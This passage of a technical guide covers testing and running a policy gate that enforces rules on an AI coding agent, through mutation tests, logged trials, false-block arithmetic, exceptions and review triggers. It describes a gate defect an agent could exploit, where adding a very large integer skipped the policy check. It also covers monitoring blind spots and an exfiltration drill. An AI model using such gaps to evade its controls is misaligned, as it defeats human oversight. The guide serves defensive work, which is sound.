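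The request can also change before it reaches the gate. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested one policy at four enforcement points: inside the agent's code, in front of an MCP server, on the network and in a coding agent's hook. In one experiment, Shaw made the connecting software drop a call's arguments before the policy check. The decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and in those cases only a comparison with the original request revealed the fault. The missing arguments would matter once a rule depended on them.

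Handwritten cases cover only what their author thought of, so Shaw also used a program to generate 1,360 more, with unusual numbers, characters and addresses. These had no expected decision and tested only whether the enforcement points gave the same decision. Five of them exposed a defect the handwritten cases had missed. If a call contained a whole number of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook did not check it against the policy. In sessions set to fail open, the hook neither stopped the call nor recorded a decision. An agent could therefore avoid the policy by adding one large number to a call, although the coding agent's own permission checks might still stop it.

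The policy also allowed calls that had no destination, because it treated the list of permitted destinations as not applicable to them. The parser team should therefore include a test request with no branch or address and expect a refusal. Shaw built both the system and the tests, so the results show what such testing can find but not how common these defects are in other products.

### Damaging a rule on purpose

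A gate can pass every case in a table that leaves some rules untested. Mutation testing finds those rules. A tester makes one small change to the policy or the gate's code, such as deleting a condition, and runs the table again on the changed copy, called a mutant. A failed case shows that the table detects the change. If the mutant survives, meaning every case passes, either the table has a gap or the change didn't affect the gate's behavior.

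Suppose the parser team removes the condition "the sandbox is on" from the rule that allows tests. Case 5 still returns allow, and the other five cases don't involve running tests, so the mutant survives even though the agent could now run its own code without a sandbox. The team adds a seventh case, which runs the same test with the sandbox off and expects a refusal. That case fails on the mutant and passes once the team restores the condition.

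Next, the team deletes the ban on merging. Default deny still blocks the merge, but case 6 fails because the deciding rule is no longer rule 4.

A lost restriction is especially easy to miss because the agent's ordinary work continues. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent systems. Three kinds of ordinary test suite, including one that checked whether each agent could do its job, caught only 19% to 28% of the mutants that deleted a restriction. They caught 40% to 56% of those that let an agent make a forbidden call, because agents only occasionally tried such a call unprompted.

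A fourth suite, which tried every forbidden call, caught all the mutants, but this was guaranteed because the researchers counted only mutants it could catch. The ordinary suites were also the researchers' own approximations of common practice. Even so, the ordinary suites missed mutants for a reason that applies to any agent, which is that completed tasks don't show whether a ban still works.

A permission added by mistake needs a different test. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to turn written policies into access rules. Its tests came from the policy's sentences, so they could not detect an extra permission that no sentence mentioned. Mutation testing exposed this gap, and the researchers fixed it. The parser team can look for extra permissions by trying actions that its policy never mentions, such as deleting a branch, and checking that they are refused.

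### Moving a gate from Windows to Linux

In an October 2026 study, Jing, an independent researcher working alone, used these methods to test a gate moved from Windows to Linux. The gate passed all 61 cases in a fixed table, in two rounds. The tests then caught 46 of 50 deliberately introduced defects.

Three of the four surviving changes revealed missing cases. One involved leaving `su`, which switches to another user's account, off the list of privileged tools. The other two concerned how the gate matched folders and followed symbolic links. The fourth depended on which files were in the test folder, and the tests caught it after one file there was deleted. In an earlier round that compared only decisions, six changes to the gate's reasons had survived. Comparing the reasons as well caught five of them.

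In the test described earlier, the gate reduced the number of scripts with harmful effects from 25 out of 65 to none and blocked no harmless scripts. Jing then replaced the gate with AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can use, using a profile with the same policy. Eight harmful effects remained, partly because a profile that grants a program access to a folder can't also stop it from destroying the folder's contents. AppArmor is still useful as a second layer behind the gate.

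Only eight of the 65 scripts were harmless, which is too few to measure false blocks. A gate that blocked 31% of harmless scripts would still have about a 5% chance of letting all eight through (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The result also depended on treating "ask" as permission to continue. When Jing treated "ask" as a refusal, the gate blocked all eight, because it had returned "ask" in response to comments and other text that the test generator had put around each action. With that text removed, it blocked none. A team should therefore test a gate on exactly the text it will receive in use.

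The Linux gate did worse on older cases than on the fixed table. Jing converted 216 cases from the Windows study, and the gate allowed 30 actions that should have been refused according to the original results. Jing had predicted none. Twenty of the 30 came from problems in converting the cases. The other ten could be real gaps, which arose because the Windows rules protected certain names, while the Linux gate protects locations. Jing wrote the rules, the fixed table and the mutants, so one oversight could affect all three. A colleague who didn't write the policy should therefore add some of the parser team's cases.

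The study also audited 82 Windows rules that were hard to transfer. Automatic conversion had left 57 of them for manual review, and Jing had originally labelled the other 25 as having no Linux counterpart.

| Result | Rules | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Re-expressed | 43 | Linux has an equivalent action, which the rule can name instead |
| Different mechanism | 21 | The same protection works in another way or already existed |
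| Not applicable | 16 | The rule had no use in this Linux set-up |
| Unresolved | 2 | Jing could not settle how to translate the rule |

One rule was more dangerous than those with no translation because it appeared to translate perfectly. It protected a folder by looking up `%windir%`, a variable that holds the location of the Windows system folder. Windows ignores case in variable names, but on Linux `%windir%` and `%WINDIR%` would be separate variables. If only `%WINDIR%` holds the location, a rule that looks up `%windir%` protects a different folder or nothing. The rule still loads without an error, so a team would discover the problem only by trying to change a file in the folder that the rule should protect.

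The state of the test machine can also affect the results. In one of Jing's runs, the gate's score fell to 59 out of 61 and a harmful effect seemed to get through. An earlier run had altered the test disk, and the score returned to 61 after Jing restored the disk. The parser team should start every test from a fresh copy of the repository and record which version it used.

### The logged trial

Even a good table won't include everything an agent does in a week of real work. In a logged trial, the gate evaluates each action and records what it would have done, but doesn't enforce the decision. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes this feature in Amazon's gateway for agents, which counts how often a trial rule matches and how often it would have changed the outcome. AWS calls such a change a decision flip. If the trial records no decision flips, enforcing the rule won't block the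 current work.

AWS recommends using days or weeks of real traffic to choose a content filter's threshold. The same advice suits command rules, because a short trial may miss monthly jobs. If an enforced rule causes trouble, the team can switch it back to logging instead of deleting it.

AWS's gateway lets a team test one rule or the whole policy without enforcing it. Testing the whole policy suspends every rule, including those already in force, so a team adding a rule to a working policy should test only that rule. The parser team's first trial covers the whole policy, so other controls have to limit the damage. The sandbox stays on, the agent's token can't change the main branch, and the code host still requires a review.

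A trial can quickly expose a systematic mistake. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a trial of a system that checks an agent's output rather than its commands. On the first day, the system raised a false alarm about star ratings that repeated across roughly ten sources. The researchers fixed the rule that day, and the next 26 days passed without an alarm. If they had enforced the rule from the start, the false alarm would have recurred daily. The lack of later alarms doesn't show that the system would detect a real problem, since there may have been none.

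A trial can also go wrong at the end if the new policy never takes effect. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway that reports the saved and enforced versions of a policy separately, so administrators can check when a change is live. Without such a feature, the parser team can attempt case 6 and check the log for the policy version.

A trial can't show how the agent will respond to a refusal, because the agent never receives one. The parser team should therefore enforce a few rules first, such as the bans on merging and on changing settings, and watch how the agent responds.

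### When dangerous commands are rare

A trial log contains mostly safe commands, so even a small false-block rate produces more false blocks than real catches. CARE's rates in the main test by Liu and colleagues illustrate this: it detected 75.91% of dangerous commands and blocked 0.91% of safe ones. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 10 are dangerous:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
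|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 10 × 0.7591 ≈ 7.6 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Safe | 9,990 × 0.0091 ≈ 91 | 9,899 | 9,990 |

Only about one in 13 blocked commands is dangerous. In the original test, 40% of all commands were dangerous, so 167 of the 170 blocked commands were too. CARE performs equally well in both cases, but the mix of commands differs. Liu and colleagues warn that their scores on evenly mixed test sets don't describe real use.

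False blocks also add up over a session. If an agent runs 50 safe commands, the chance that CARE blocks at least one is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.0091)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%
```

The share of dangerous commands used here, one in a thousand, is invented, and a team's own agent may issue far fewer. The calculation also assumes that CARE would perform as it did in the test. But the false-block rate comes from only three commands out of 329, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.6%, which would mean about 30 to 260 blocked commands instead of 91.

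The 37% figure also depends on false blocks being independent. Agents repeat commands, so false blocks probably cluster in some sessions. At the same average rate, fewer than 37% of sessions would then have at least one false block. The assumption also fails for dangerous commands if an attacker can try repeatedly, because they can reuse any wording that gets through.

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a trial of 1,000 commands has more than a one-in-three chance of containing no dangerous commands. The trial is therefore a good test of false blocks but can easily miss false allows, so the team has to look for those using the harmful cases in its table.

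Someone who reads the log and finds 12 false alarms for every real one may start dismissing them all. Grouping the log by rule helps, because correcting one bad rule may remove dozens of false blocks at once. Exact rules, such as the parser team's ban on merging, produce fewer false blocks because they don't depend on an estimate of danger.

### Enforcement and exceptions

Once the gate enforces the policy, people will ask for exceptions. OpenAI recommends telling them which control blocked the action and what evidence would justify an exception. The request should name the exact action, the reason, the person responsible and an end date.

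The reviewer then has to decide whether the case is unusual or the rule is wrong. If the parser fix requires one change to the build settings, the case is unusual, so A. Okafor can make the change by hand and leave the rule alone. If the agent keeps hitting the limit of ten pushes an hour during ordinary work, the limit is probably wrong. The team should change it and add the eleventh push to the table as a harmless case.

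Saved "don't ask again" approvals are exceptions too, although nobody requests them formally. The team should collect them from the developers' settings and review them with the other exceptions.

Before adopting any policy change, the team should run its saved cases under both the old and the new policy. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) calls the result a decision diff, which lists the actions that the change would newly allow, deny or send for review. Comparing the two policy files shows which words changed, but a reader may not be able to tell from that which decisions changed.

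Jing relaxed a rule that sent a person every action without a file path. The rule was meant for actions that don't involve files, but it also covered cases where the gate had failed to find the path. After the change, the gate allowed a command to delete a folder and everything in it because a stray space kept the gate from recognising the folder's name. Rerunning the older cases revealed the mistake, and Jing added a condition to prevent it. Newly allowed actions need the closest review because users won't complain about them.

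### Changes that need a new review

OpenAI tells companies to reassess an agent when it gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a new place to run. The parser team's threat model already lists new tools and credentials as reasons to reassess, but it should add the other changes on OpenAI's list, along with a change of model.

| Change | Example for the parser agent | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
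| Tool | A harness update adds a tool for deleting branches | The tool's effects, alone and combined with others. The gate should refuse it until then |
| Credential | A replacement token can also change repository settings | The worst outcome if the gate fails |
| Model | The provider replaces the model | How the new model writes commands, in a short logged trial |
| Data source | The agent starts reading a public forum | Who can write there, and what injected text could lead to |
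| Autonomy | The agent starts running overnight | Every ask rule, and who can stop the agent |
| Place to run | The agent moves from a laptop to a build server | Every path, command name and sandbox limit |

A change of model is easy to overlook because the rules stay the same. The fixed table will still pass, since its actions don't depend on the model. But the new model may join commands differently or prefer another program, which can cause false blocks or expose a gap in the rules that the old model never reached. If the provider can replace the model without notice, the harness should record the model's version in each session so that the team can spot the change.

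OpenAI advises teams to check, before giving an agent more autonomy, that someone has approved the extra authority and that monitoring and recovery would still work. It also recommends drills, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempt to send out sensitive data. For the parser agent, the team could plant a fake password in a test repository, have the agent try to send it to an outside address, and time how long it takes to stop the session and revoke the token.

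Some changes happen too gradually to trigger a review. In Jing's system, loading the record of past approvals took about 1 millisecond with 1,000 entries and 218 milliseconds with 100,000. Rerunning the table regularly, perhaps monthly, can reveal a gate that is slowing down as well as a rule that has stopped working.

### Signs that a policy is failing

A growing number of exceptions usually means the rules no longer fit the work. If most of the exceptions concern one rule, the team should review that rule first. A rise in approval requests is a similar sign, and Millstone and colleagues recommend a policy review when it occurs, because of approval fatigue.

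A long period without refusals can also be a bad sign. The agent may have behaved perfectly, or the gate may have stopped receiving its actions. The parser team can find out which by attempting case 6 in the disposable repository. Shaw's system also counts calls without a decision record, and any increase in that count needs an explanation even if no harm occurred.

The most serious sign is that people have started using agents the company doesn't manage, since the policy has no effect on those. Asking staff may not reveal how common this is. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI. The survey covered AI tools in general, not just agents. The paper also cites a model of workplace AI use in which bans left almost as much risk as the baseline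 measures.

The parser team can look for indirect evidence, such as a developer who stops using `parser-agent` but whose commits still look like an agent's work. The team can ask that developer which refusals or delays made the managed agent too inconvenient. If the cause was a rule that blocked harmless work, the team can correct the rule and add the blocked action to its table.
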